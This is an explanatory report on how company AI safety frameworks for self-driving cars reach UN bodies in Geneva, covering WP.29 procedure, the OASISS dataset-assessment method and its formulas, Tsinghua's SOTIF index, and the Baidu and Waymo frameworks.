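# Industry AI safety frameworks before UN bodies in Geneva: what they contain and how regulators can use them

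## What a company safety framework is and how vehicle rules are made in Geneva

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company states how it decides that an AI system is safe enough to deploy and how it manages the risk that remains after deployment. Developers of self-driving cars and of the most capable general-purpose AI models publish such documents. The company chooses its own safety criteria, and it can usually revise both the criteria and the document when it likes.

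A company safety framework is a published document on how the company keeps its AI safe. Some companies bring their frameworks, or parts of them, to United Nations bodies in Geneva. For driving, the most important of these is WP.29, the forum where governments negotiate technical rules for vehicles. Showing a framework to a UN body has almost no legal effect, but regulators can learn from the document, borrow its wording or ask the company for the evidence behind it. A framework acquires legal force only when lawmakers write some part of it into a rule, and in Geneva that takes a procedure with several stages at which a text can stall.

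### What a framework contains

Driving gives the clearest examples. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. A company's framework for such a system normally starts with scope, which covers the system concerned and its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which it has to work. The framework then describes hazard identification, the company's method for finding out what could go wrong. The section on evidence and testing sets out what the company measures in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. The section on the release decision should name the threshold the system must pass and the people who judge whether it has. The framework also covers how the company monitors the system after deployment and responds to bad events. The governance section states who is responsible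 for each risk and who can halt a release.

Every safety claim in a framework holds only inside the operational design domain (ODD), so a company that defines the domain narrowly has less to prove. Experts have also argued over the term. According to session reports collected on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, a US delegate told WP.29 in March 2020 that China also wanted to use the term "operational design conditions", because ODD did not account for the state of the driver (*Revised Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles*, 2019).

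A safety case is narrower than a framework. It is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A critic can challenge any link in that structure, for instance by showing that a certain test does not support a certain claim. A framework can describe how the company builds safety cases without containing one. A safety management system (SMS) is the set of processes and responsibilities by which a manufacturer manages safety over a system's whole life. It is not software or a single document, so an auditor has to look at how the company works. The UN driving rules of June 2026 require both a safety case and an SMS, judging by the summary of the draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

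A company safety framework is one company's account of its own practice. Committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) agree on technical standards, which any company can follow and any competent outsider can use to check compliance. A law binds people and an authority enforces it, whereas standards and frameworks bind nobody until a law or a contract refers to them.

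The word "framework" can also cause confusion, because WP.29 has its own "framework document" on automated vehicles, which no company wrote. According to CLEPA's *UNECE*, a notice from the European association of automotive suppliers, the document's main purpose is to guide WP.29's working parties, and it sets their priorities and timelines. It also contains the principle that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk", meaning that it must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable accidents that result in injury or death. The principle gives drafters a goal but leaves open how anyone would know that a given system meets it, which a company framework has to address.

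### Type approval, self-certification and two treaties

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, still called WP.29 from its decades as an ordinary working party, belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE dates from 1947 and has 56 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, but any UN member state may take part in the forum, according to UNECE's guide, *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019). Countries let cars onto the market in two quite different ways, and the forum's rules have to serve both.

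Under type approval, a government authority checks a vehicle type against the rules before anyone can sell it, and the manufacturer then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply and starts selling them, and the authorities may test samples from the market afterwards. Richard Damm, chair of GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated, autonomous and connected vehicles, told reporters at a UNECE (2024) press conference that Europe, China, Japan, Australia and South Africa use type approval. Recalls are possible under both systems. A type-approval authority can ask to see the reasoning in a company's safety framework before the first sale, while a regulator under self-certification may have no reason to read it until the cars are on the road.

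The first of WP.29's two main treaties, the 1958 Agreement, is based on type approval with mutual recognition. Its members write UN Regulations together, and each chooses which ones to apply. A state that applies a regulation must accept approvals that other states applying it have granted under it, without requiring further tests or paperwork. Damm put the membership at 58 in 2024. One authority's assessment of a company's safety evidence can therefore give the company access to dozens of markets, so the authority needs to do it well.

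The treaty does include safeguards. An authority may grant approvals only if it has the technical competence, and it must review the manufacturer's production controls at least every three years. If another state finds that approved vehicles don't meet the technical requirements, it can ban their sale until the manufacturer fixes the fault. The authority that gave the approval has three months, or six with an extension, to get the fault fixed or withdraw the approval.

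The 1998 Agreement does not include mutual recognition. Its members agree on global technical regulations (GTRs), and each then takes the text through its own law-making process. A state that voted for a GTR must start that process, but it may decide against adopting the text if it gives the UN Secretary-General its reasons.

UNECE explains that the 1998 Agreement, the weaker arrangement, suits countries that are not ready or able to commit to recognising other countries' approvals. The United States signed it first, on the day it opened. The 1958 Agreement formally allows self-certification, but a state that applies a UN Regulation must still accept foreign approvals under it, which is hard to reconcile with a system in which the government approves nothing in advance. China's position is more puzzling, because it approves vehicle types at home, yet UNECE's guide lists it only as a member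 of the 1998 Agreement. UNECE gives no reasons for individual countries, but China most likely wants a say in the common text without having to admit cars on the basis of another country's approval.

The biggest car markets are split between the treaties, so a subject of worldwide interest tends to need two texts. The June 2026 driving rules therefore come as both a UN Regulation and a GTR.

### From an informal document to a vote

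It is easy to submit a paper to this system. Under the rules of procedure, participants may hand out an informal document before or during a session if the chairperson authorises it and it relates to an item on the agenda. Official documents normally have to be ready six weeks ahead. The secretariat puts informal documents online where possible, but they are papers for discussion and have no legal force. A company could truthfully announce that the UN had posted its paper, but the posting would not imply that anyone had endorsed it.

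Informal documents can later become official, however. At GRVA's May 2026 session, OICA, the international organisation of carmakers, had an informal paper on automated lane-keeping systems that may be active in a country other than the one that approved them. The agenda for September, UNECE's *Ordre du jour provisoire de la vingt-sixième session* (2026), lists the same proposal as an official document with a UN symbol.

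A participant submits a written proposal for a new rule to WP.29, a coordinating committee reviews it, and WP.29 assigns the work to one of six working parties. Proposals on automated driving go to GRVA, which WP.29 created in 2018 out of its former working party on brakes and running gear. The working party often hands the drafting to an informal working group (IWG). GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to GRVA* (2026) defines an IWG as a group of government and industry experts who develop proposals free of the UN's formal rules of procedure. An IWG cannot adopt anything, so its draft goes back to the working party and then to WP.29.

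GRVA reviews drafts and can correct them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its experts found in May 2026 that the group drafting the driving rules had left out agreed content from one of the group's own working papers, and they prepared the revisions before sending the texts on.

WP.29 itself meets in March, June and November. All participants, including those without a vote, can discuss a recommendation there. If nobody raises a substantive objection, WP.29 passes the text to the committee of the relevant treaty, which includes only the parties to that treaty. A new UN Regulation needs a four-fifths majority of those present and voting. A GTR needs consensus, so a single objection blocks it. However, an objector that doesn't explain its objection in writing within 60 days is counted as having voted in favour.

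By the time a text comes to a vote, the argument is usually over. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that 35 of the 62 parties applying UN Regulation No. 177 were present for the vote on one recent text under that regulation, and all 35 voted yes. The European Union, which casts the votes of its member states, settles its position before each session through a Council decision. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), dated 1 June, recommended support for the driving rules and everything else the EU had to decide on at a session that opened on 23 June. A company that first gets involved in the week of the vote is therefore too late to change much, and any influence its material has will come earlier, while the experts are still drafting.

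After a successful vote, the UN Secretary-General notifies the parties of the new regulation, which fails if more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The United Nations (2026) issued that notice for the automated driving regulation on 30 July 2026, so the period runs to the end of January 2027. A GTR has no such waiting period, but it applies to vehicles in a state only once that state puts it into national law.

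### How a company gets a hearing

Countries and the EU take part in full in WP.29. Companies have no vote and no seat in their own name. Non-governmental organisations, which in UN usage include trade associations, attend in a consultative capacity. They need consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council or, without it, permission from WP.29's coordinating committee. In June 2026 the committee authorised SAE China to take part, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

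UNECE's list of regular attendees includes Consumers International, the World Blind Union, and standards bodies such as ISO and SAE International, but most of the list is industry groups. OICA represents carmakers, CLEPA represents suppliers, and separate associations cover tyres, trailers, motorcycles and brake linings. These groups supply technical data, sometimes pay for tests, and at times draft amendments when the experts ask for them. They also do clerical work, which matters more than it sounds. For example, the American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, provided the secretary of an earlier expert group on requirements for automated vehicles.

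So a single company has to take part through someone else. Its engineers can attend as a government's experts. In November 2020, the "expert from Japan" who briefed one WP.29 group on communication between vehicles worked for Mazda. The company's trade association can submit a paper. The company can also work with a partner outside the industry, as the British driving-software company Wayve did with the University of Warwick on a 2025 method for judging datasets. The chairperson may also invite other people to speak. The government route probably has the most influence, because a state can later vote for what its expert proposed. It is also the hardest for outsiders to trace, since a session report may give the expert's country but not the employer.

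It is easy to get a hearing at GRVA. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how AI affects animals, asked GRVA's experts to count animals as "other road users" in the driving rules. Some of the experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They did not reject the idea, and agreed to discuss it again at the drafting group's July meeting in Brussels, after the June vote on the rules.

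Car companies also speak at another UN body in Geneva, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). It sets technical standards for telecommunications and brings governments and companies together to discuss them, but it does not make vehicle rules. François Guichard, GRVA's secretary, said at the 2024 UNECE press conference that WP.29 is the only body that deals with vehicle regulations at the global level. In 2020, WP.29 proposed sending delegates to the Future Networked Car, an annual event that the ITU organises. A framework that a company presents there may well reach the same officials, but it is less directly connected to vehicle rulemaking than an informal document before GRVA.

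### What "noted" and "adopted" commit anyone to

UN session reports use a small set of verbs that are easy to read too much into. If a company "presented" its framework, it described the framework to delegates, and only the presenter vouches for the content. A body that "noted" the framework has acknowledged receiving the information. In November 2020, for example, WP.29 noted information from the ITU's representative about radio frequencies for vehicles and postponed further discussion until March.

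"Welcomed" is warmer, but it creates no duty. GlobalAutoRegs records that in 2020 a British delegate welcomed a presentation on automated vehicles, then immediately asked whether the group had decided on a basic term. "Endorsed" goes further, since WP.29 uses it for road maps and work plans that then guide its own working parties, but it places no new obligations on states.

"Adopted" needs the most care because its meaning depends on which body adopts a text. When GRVA adopted the automated driving texts in May 2026, it agreed to forward them for a vote. When the committee of the 1958 Agreement adopted the regulation in June, UN News (2026) reasonably reported a new regulatory framework, but the United Nations still called the text a draft in its notice of 30 July. The regulation becomes binding only after the objection period, and only for states that have neither objected nor given notice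 that they will not apply it.

The UN's legal office has advised that only the authentic texts on which the 1958 committee voted are legally binding, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the secretariat announced a disclaimer for other versions. Explanatory material has an even lower status. The draft guidance on the new driving rules offers interpretation and examples without adding obligations, GlobalAutoRegs reports. If such guidance includes a company's method, an approval authority may use it to interpret a requirement, but a manufacturer can still try to meet the requirement another way.

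## A method for judging training and test data: the Wayve and Warwick proposal of 2025

In September 2025 Siddartha Khastgir, a professor at the University of Warwick, presented GRVA with a method for judging whether the data used to train and test a self-driving system suit the place where it will drive. WMG, Warwick's engineering and manufacturing department, developed the method with Wayve and called it OASISS, short for "ODD-based AI Safety In autonomouS Systems". OASISS is much narrower than a company safety framework because it deals only with data.

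### Why Wayve needs a test for data

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes Wayve's AV2.0 system as a single neural network that learns every driving task directly from data. Older designs have separate modules for seeing, planning and steering, and engineers can examine each of them. An end-to-end system like Wayve's has no line of code for driving in the rain that an inspector could read, so the data are one of the few things an outsider can inspect before the car moves.

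The work was part of DriveSafeAI, a research project. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) puts the project's value at £1.9 million, while the university's project page, *Test Scenario*, gives £1.8 million. The money came from a competition funded by a joint unit of two UK government departments. The project's stated aims include developing methods and tools for the whole industry and helping to "create the evidence to underpin future AI regulation and policy". An independent advisory committee comments on the approach.

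So Wayve helped design, with public money, an assessment method for future rules that it will have to follow. That is not improper, but a regulator should check the method before using it.

### The inputs

OASISS works on scenarios, which are structured descriptions of driving situations. A scenario might specify an urban road at dusk in light rain, with heavy traffic and a pedestrian about to cross. Developers use scenarios to train and test a system, often in simulation.

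The assessor also needs descriptions of the system's ODD and of its target operational domain (TOD), the conditions the system will actually meet where the company deploys it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from an ISO standard on describing ODDs, and note that the TOD is often broader than the ODD. In Warwick's example, a car that isn't designed for snow has to operate in London, where it occasionally snows, so snow is in the TOD but outside the ODD.

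This is better than looking at the ODD alone, because the company chooses its ODD but cannot control the weather in London.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, lists nine properties that safety-relevant data should have, including accuracy, traceability and independence between datasets. OASISS focuses on completeness and representativeness, according to MATT3R's *OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*. MATT3R sells driving data and test scenarios, and its article combines a summary of the OASISS paper with advice on using its products. The scoring details below that come from MATT3R are therefore secondhand.

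### Completeness

To check completeness, the assessor looks in the dataset for each condition in the ODD and the TOD and scores it yes or no. MATT3R describes these scores at three levels: the element of a scenario, the values that the element can take, and what OASISS calls micro-parameters.

Micro-parameters are small details that can affect what a camera picks up but that an ODD normally leaves out, such as the reflectivity of a pedestrian's coat, the wear on lane markings or the angle of the sun. A dataset might include traffic lights without recording which colour they showed as the car approached, or pedestrians without recording whether a parked van hid them. The developer can specify these details in the scenario or in a separate parameter file, and the assessor scores them either way.

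The check also covers conditions outside the ODD that the car may meet. If the car isn't designed to drive in snow, the dataset should still contain snow so that the developer can find out whether the car handles it safely, for instance by recognising that it has reached its limits and stopping.

The method produces a score and a list of gaps. The list is probably more useful to a regulator because it shows what to ask about, whereas a dataset could score 94% and still lack a very important condition. Yes-or-no scoring is also lenient. If one snowy scenario is enough for a yes, a dataset with one light snowfall scores as well on snow as a dataset with a thousand blizzards.

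### Representativeness

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explain that representativeness in OASISS means how closely the shares of operating conditions in the scenarios match those in the place of deployment. The categories come from ISO's list of operating factors. A continuous quantity such as rainfall must first be divided into bins (no rain, light, moderate, heavy), and MATT3R reports that OASISS aligns its bins with standard categories. The real-world shares can come from weather records, maps, accident data and road trials.

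The next step is to calculate how far apart the two distributions are. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou's paper, which shares three authors with the one that introduced OASISS, uses two measures of this distance. Their formulas make the idea precise, though the original scoring may differ from them in detail.

The simpler measure is the total variation distance. For each category k, take the share in the dataset, s_k, and the share in the real world, r_k. Add up the absolute differences and halve the result:

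TVD = ½ × Σ |s_k − r_k|

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A distance of 0.05 means that any group of conditions has a share in the dataset within five percentage points of its share in the world.

The alternative is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Here one first averages the two distributions, giving m_k = ½(s_k + r_k), and then measures how far each of them lies from that average:

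JSD = ½ × Σ s_k log(s_k / m_k) + ½ × Σ r_k log(r_k / m_k)

It is also 0 for identical distributions. It is more sensitive than the total variation distance when a rare condition is missing altogether. The London example below shows that this can matter a lot in practice.

Warwick's claim that OASISS is the first framework of its kind is true only in a fairly narrow sense. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 method from de Gelder's group for comparing generated scenarios with real driving, and a 2023 paper by Langner's group that treats representativeness as a statistical distance between road-test data and the ODD. OASISS seems to be newer in combining these checks with completeness, micro-parameters and a formal place for justifying shortfalls.

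### The acceptability argument

Hardly any dataset will pass both checks in full, so in the last step the developer explains the failures and gives evidence that the system is still safe to operate. One legitimate explanation is that the missing detail does not affect how the car drives. The developer can test this with a sensitivity analysis, for example by varying the paint on the kerb in simulation. If the car drives the same way each time, a shortage of worn kerb paint in the data is harmless.

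The University of Warwick links this step to the claim that OASISS is "system-agnostic", meaning it works for any design of driving system. The data checks take no account of how a particular car works, so the developer has to supply that knowledge afterwards. Most of the safety judgement therefore takes place in this step, the only one of the three without a score.

### London, with invented numbers

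The figures in this example are made up. A company wants to run a driverless service in London. Its ODD includes dry weather and rain but excludes snow. The company has 10,000 scenarios and knows from weather and traffic records how driving time in the city divides up.

| Weather | Share of driving time in London | Share of scenarios | In the dataset? | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
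| Dry | 89% | 96% | Yes | +7 |
| Rain | 10% | 4% | Yes | −6 |
| Snow | 1% | 0% | No | −1 |

The dataset scores two out of three on completeness because it falls short on snow. For representativeness, the total variation distance is half of 7 + 6 + 1 percentage points, or 0.07. The JSD is about 0.011 with natural logarithms and about 0.016 with base 2, so anyone who sets a limit for it should state the base.

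Snow accounts for one-fourteenth of the total variation distance but nearly a third of the JSD. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare only conditions that belong to both the ODD and the TOD. Under that rule, snow is left out of the calculation, the distance falls to about 0.06, and only the completeness check would show that snow is missing.

The company might defend its rain data by showing that braking distances and lane-keeping errors were the same in light rain as on dry roads, so 400 rainy scenarios are enough. A regulator should then ask about heavy rain. Or the company might replace 600 dry scenarios with rainy ones, which is the better answer if it can get them.

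On snow, the company might argue that it checks the forecast and keeps its cars in the depot when snow is likely, and that a car caught in sudden snow will detect it and pull over. But with no snow in the data, the company has no evidence that the car can distinguish snow from heavy rain or a dirty lens. OASISS works well here because it turns a vague assurance into a request for specific evidence, namely scenarios in which snow begins halfway through a trip and results showing where and how quickly the car stopped.

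Suppose the company now fixes everything in the table, so that the shares for weather match London exactly, and that 34% of both the city's driving and the scenarios take place at night. Weather and time of day then each have a distance of 0. But all the rainy scenarios might take place during the day. If rainy nights make up 4% of driving time in London, the distance for weather and time of day taken together is 0.08, which is worse than for the original dataset.

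### A good score and a bad driver

A car can drive badly in London even if its training data matches London perfectly. A neural network trained on a thousand examples of cyclists in the rain may learn to rely on something irrelevant, such as their bright jackets. Because the method is system-agnostic, two companies could train different networks on the same scenarios and get identical OASISS scores, even if one car brakes for cyclists and the other doesn't. Warwick therefore goes too far in announcing that the framework will determine whether a self-driving system is safe enough to operate. Poor coverage is a good reason for suspicion, but full coverage is weak evidence of safety unless someone has also tested how the car behaves.

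The Warwick and Wayve researchers are more modest in their technical work. Chen and colleagues, who include Barbier, the Wayve co-author of the OASISS paper, set out a safety case for AV2.0 in which an "OASISS scoring report" is one item of evidence for claims about the system's requirements. Their template divides development, testing and operation into fifteen stages and can produce at least 150 subcases. Other parts cover matters such as the testers' competence and the company's handling of incidents. Treating a dataset score as one item among many seems about right. However, the published parts of the template do not set a minimum score for the dataset.

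Applying representativeness to test data raises another problem. A test collection that mirrors London consists mostly of dry weather, and much of it will be uneventful. A good tester would rather focus on rain, darkness and children running into the road. In their numerical example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give bad weather 1.4 times the normal weight and night 1.25 times, because rare but dangerous conditions need enough tests. A dataset can therefore score worse because its makers took care to include more difficult conditions.

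A fairly standard solution is for testers to oversample the hard cases, then weight each result by how often its case occurs in the real world when they estimate how often the car would fail in service. They could also report the direction of each gap, since too much snow is a very different fault from too little. But a regulator who adopted a single distance and a single limit for both training and test data would penalise the wrong thing.

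### Too many combinations

The rainy-night problem gets worse with each added factor. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use five factors (weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed) with two values each, which gives 32 combinations. Twenty such factors would give more than a million combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 scenarios would miss at least 99% of them. Real ODDs have many factors, and some, such as rain, have more than two values.

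*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can list every driving situation, and argues that the usual tree-like descriptions of a domain are too simple. Chen and colleagues also accept that nobody can test the whole domain, so the question is how to choose the combinations that matter.

OASISS does include checks on joint distributions, and MATT3R reports that expert drivers help to pick out the influential combinations. This is sensible, since an experienced driver knows that low sun on a wet road is dangerous. But drivers learn from human eyesight and human mistakes, and a camera and a neural network may fail on combinations that no person would find difficult. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) points out that descriptions of an operating domain rest on human understanding of what varies.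 If nobody thought of a factor, it has no category, so the dataset can't lose points for leaving it out.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by modelling only the relevant dependencies. Their example assumes that weather and speed depend on the type of road and that traffic depends on the time of day, and treats everything else as unrelated. Experts therefore have to know the relevant dependencies beforehand. The researchers recommend a sensitivity analysis where experts aren't sure and have to assume independence.

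Aviation has the same difficulty. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the European aviation safety agency wants evidence of both completeness and representativeness for AI systems, and most existing research addresses completeness. In aviation, completeness means covering the combinations of conditions, which is a much harder test than finding each condition somewhere in the data. As of August 2026, no full process in the literature satisfied both requirements. It would therefore be premature for a vehicle regulator to assume that the OASISS team had solved the problem, and unfair to blame the team for not having done so.

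### Who decides what is close enough

In the London example the distance was 0.07, but the formula gives no way to tell whether that is good. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest improving a scenario collection until the discrepancy is below an "acceptable level", but they don't set one. A limit that makes sense for weather may be far too loose for rare hazards, such as a child in the road, that make up a tiny share of driving time but carry much of the risk.

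The limit also means little unless someone sets the categories first. Merging categories can never increase the total variation distance and often reduces it. For example, the dataset without rainy nights scored a perfect 0 when the assessor looked at weather and time of day separately. A developer who wants a good score therefore has an incentive to use broad categories, and standard bins only partly solve this problem. A regulator would have to prescribe the categories, the measure and the limit together.

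Then there is the question of where the real-world shares come from. Most methods take some set of real-world records as the truth. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reasonably object that such records are often sparse, and propose to treat the real-world shares as uncertain. Their method starts with a prior estimate for each category, y_k, which may come from experts or published statistics. The analyst gives this estimate the weight of n₀ imaginary observations and then adds n real ones, of which c_k fall into category k. The new estimate is

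r_k = (n₀ × y_k + c_k) / (n₀ + n)

Since nobody knows exactly how much to trust the prior estimate, the analyst tries a range of values for n₀ and reports the distance as a range. A wide range is a sign that the company needs more data about the city. Reporting the range is a good and honest way to present a score to a regulator.

The numerical example is less convincing. The authors generate 1,600 scenarios, deliberately tilted towards difficult conditions, and find a distance from the real world of between 0.0011 and 0.0045. They conclude that the collection is highly representative. But the 1,600 "real" observations appear to have been the scenarios themselves. With n₀ at 10, the dataset would then count 160 times as much as the prior estimate of the world, so the updated estimate would consist almost entirely of the dataset and would be bound to resemble it. The reported distance also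 roughly doubles each time n₀ doubles, as the formula predicts in that case. Recalculated from the probabilities and weights in the paper, the distance between the tilted scenarios and the prior estimate is about 0.1, dozens of times the reported figure.

The example is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a precise-looking score can be wrong. The two distributions often come from the same limited data and may share its biases, and the authors leave this dependence to future work. A regulator should insist that the real-world shares come from a source independent of the company's dataset, such as the traffic surveys and weather archives the authors mention.

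### The developer's excuses

The developer writes the acceptability argument, so it could excuse its own gaps. Warwick responds that the process makes developers show the shortcomings of their systems and gives the authorities clarity about them. This response has some merit, because a written excuse for a named gap is much easier to challenge than silence, and a company that has declared its missing snow scenarios can't later claim it never considered them.

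But a safety case only works if someone challenges it. Assurance 2.0, the safety-case method that Chen and colleagues use, provides for this with "defeaters". A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false, and the company has to answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. In the snow example, a defeater might be that the car mistakes snow for fog and keeps going. If the company's own engineers think up all the defeaters, they may well stop at the ones they can answer. An approval authority or an independent laboratory could write some of them instead, but it would need to see the scenarios and test results as well as the scoring report.

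### Tsinghua's alternative

At the same session, Wang Hong of Tsinghua University, a member of the Chinese delegation, presented a different approach to GRVA: a safety index based on SOTIF, the "safety of the intended functionality". SOTIF concerns dangers that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a working camera fails to pick out a grey lorry against a grey sky. Tsinghua University's *SOTIF Index-Based Driving Safety Evaluation Method for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports that the team had worked on the index with more than 80 Chinese organisations.

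The index is modelled on the European emissions standards, which began with Euro 1 and became stricter over three decades. It would rise in steps from 1.0 to 4.0, according to GRVA's *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025). A set of test scenarios replaces the emissions test cycle, with 100 categories ready for the first level. Instead of an exhaust laboratory, the tests use one that puts a real vehicle into simulated weather and traffic. The team also presented results for several vehicles it had tested with a Chinese testing institute.

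Tsinghua's method addresses the main weakness of OASISS because it tests what the car does. It also offers a way to handle thresholds, since regulators could tighten the level over time. The advantages of OASISS are that it can show what is missing from a company's data before anyone builds a test, and that it adapts to where the car is deployed. A regulator could use both, with the results of the data check helping to decide which tests to run.

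The comparison with emissions is shaky, though. A laboratory can measure the pollutants from an exhaust pipe, but no instrument can measure how well a company has dealt with dangerous situations that nobody yet knows about, which the index also has to cover. Even for known situations, descriptions of what the index measures differ. Tsinghua's account refers to the rate at which known unsafe scenarios are "converted", presumably into safe ones, whereas the GRVA report refers to how complete the list of them is. Emissions tests can also be misleading. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. A network trained on 100 published categories might do well in those and poorly elsewhere without anyone intending to cheat.

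### What GRVA did with the proposal

GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2025) lists two OASISS documents for the session, GRVA-23-25 of 19 September and GRVA-23-34 of 22 September, the opening day. Both are titled "Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems" and give WMG as the source. The list does not show that Wayve, a driving company, helped create the method, although Warwick disclosed this in its announcement.

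The agenda, GRVA's *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025), lists both papers under "Other submissions". The entry for WMG's *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) has no status listed. Warwick's announcement, published less than two weeks after the session, mentions the presentation but no decision or request from GRVA. By the usual meaning of these terms, GRVA heard the presentation on OASISS but took no further action.

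Neither the entry nor the announcement connects OASISS with any later UN text. UN Regulation No. 185, the driving regulation of June 2026, contains duties on test coverage, but a resemblance to OASISS would be weak evidence of influence, because the 2024 ISO specification had already listed completeness and representativeness among the properties of good data. WMG's first paper also came late to influence the regulation, since it reached GRVA on 19 September 2025, the same day as a consolidated draft of the driving rules.

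GRVA's own work on scenarios was moving in another direction. At that session GRVA (2025) endorsed the summary of a Paris workshop that had singled out the safety of cars after deployment and the sharing of information about each country's traffic rules and infrastructure. By January 2026, according to GRVA's *Scenario-based assessments*, the participants had turned from a scenario database to a tool for sharing the information from which others can build scenarios. Such a tool could still help with OASISS. If governments published reliable figures on their roads, weather and traffic, a company would no longer have to supply both the dataset and the description of real-world conditions that the assessor compares it with.

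Regulators may still use the proposal. WP.29 decided in 2025 to set up a group on AI in vehicles, and the United Kingdom, whose government paid for DriveSafeAI, provides one of its co-chairs. The group that continues the work on the driving rules is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its agenda includes SOTIF and end-to-end systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

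## Robotaxi operators' frameworks: Baidu Apollo and Waymo at an ITU session

On 11 July 2025, two robotaxi operators, Baidu Apollo from China and Waymo from the United States, spoke at a UN event in Geneva. Both already had driverless cars on the road, so they could discuss results as well as methods. Baidu showed a safety framework on one slide and gave impressive safety figures without sources. Waymo also gave impressive figures, many of which outsiders can check, but it had published its framework elsewhere.

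### The session

The session, "Future of smart mobility", took place on the Centre Stage of the AI for Good Global Summit at Palexpo in Geneva. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), the speakers were Helen Pan, general manager of Baidu Apollo, Vincent Vanhoucke, a distinguished engineer at Waymo, and François Guichard of UNECE. The session was part of a day on AI standards that ITU organised with two standards bodies, and it consisted of talks rather than negotiations.

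All three speakers are also listed for the Future Networked Car Symposium, held on the same day in Room W of the same building, according to ITU's *Future Networked Car Symposium FNC-2025* (2025). Pan and Vanhoucke were panellists at a third event there, on the prospects for driverless cars, according to ITU's *Driving the Future* (2025). Pan's slides are on the symposium's website, but ITU's summary of the Centre Stage session contains the same figures, so she probably used much the same material at both.

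### Baidu's nine items

One of the twelve slides in Pan's *Reimagining Mobility* presents "Our Safety Framework", which has nine items on three levels. The behavioural level covers how the car drives, the architectural level covers how Baidu builds it, and the foundational level covers the work and the organisation that support both. The slide lists only the items' names, so the right-hand column of this table is a suggestion of what an outsider would have to see.

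| Level | Item | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Robust driving competence | The ODD, the test scenarios and the pass mark for each |
| Behavioural | Conflict management | Results from simulated near-collisions, and the standard of driving that Baidu compares them with |
| Behavioural | Social behaviour and acceptance | Something measurable, such as hard braking or blocked traffic per 1,000 km |
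| Architectural | System safety | The hazard analysis, and tests in which engineers disable sensors, computers or brakes |
| Architectural | Cybersecurity | The attacks Baidu considered, and the results of an outside team's attempts to break in |
| Architectural | Vehicle safety, active and passive | Emergency-braking and crash-test results for the driverless model |
| Foundational | Verification and validation, with data feedback loops | Evidence that simulations predict behaviour on the road, and records linking incidents to software changes |
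| Foundational | Operational safety | Response times of remote staff, and a log of stranded cars |
| Foundational | Safety culture and governance | The names of the people who can stop a release, and cases in which they did |

Some of these are far easier to check than others. A laboratory can repeat a crash test, but an auditor assessing safety culture has to interview staff and read meeting minutes. The feedback loop may be the easiest item to accept on trust, because any company that collects driving data has some kind of loop. A regulator should ask for a few real cases, including what went wrong, how long the fix took and whether it caused new problems.

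According to Pan's other slides, Baidu's RT6 car has more than 40 sensors and six layers of "minimal risk conditions", which are safe states, such as a stop at the roadside, that the car falls back on when something fails. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* includes an account of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, with numbered requirements. One is that the system must process huge amounts of data in real time. To show that the system meets this requirement, the account cites chips that perform over 1,200 trillion operations per second, but that speed doesn't show whether the system makes the right decisions.

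Baidu may well have all the evidence in the table, and a conference slide would not normally include a hazard analysis. But this slide gives a regulator little more than a list of topics to ask about.

### Waymo's safety case

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* came out in 2020, and Waymo (2023) built on it with an approach to safety cases. The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Regulators already use this notion. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, and in the EU's 2022 rules on automated driving, both of which take human driving as the baseline. Like WP.29's principle on non-tolerable risk, the phrase does not define which risks are acceptable, so more detailed criteria have to do so.

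Waymo divides hazards into three groups. An architectural hazard might be a sensor failure, and a behavioural hazard might be a left turn in front of an oncoming car. An in-service operational hazard comes from running the service, such as a stationary robotaxi blocking a fire engine. Two of Baidu's levels have almost the same names, but Waymo also explains what it does with each group.

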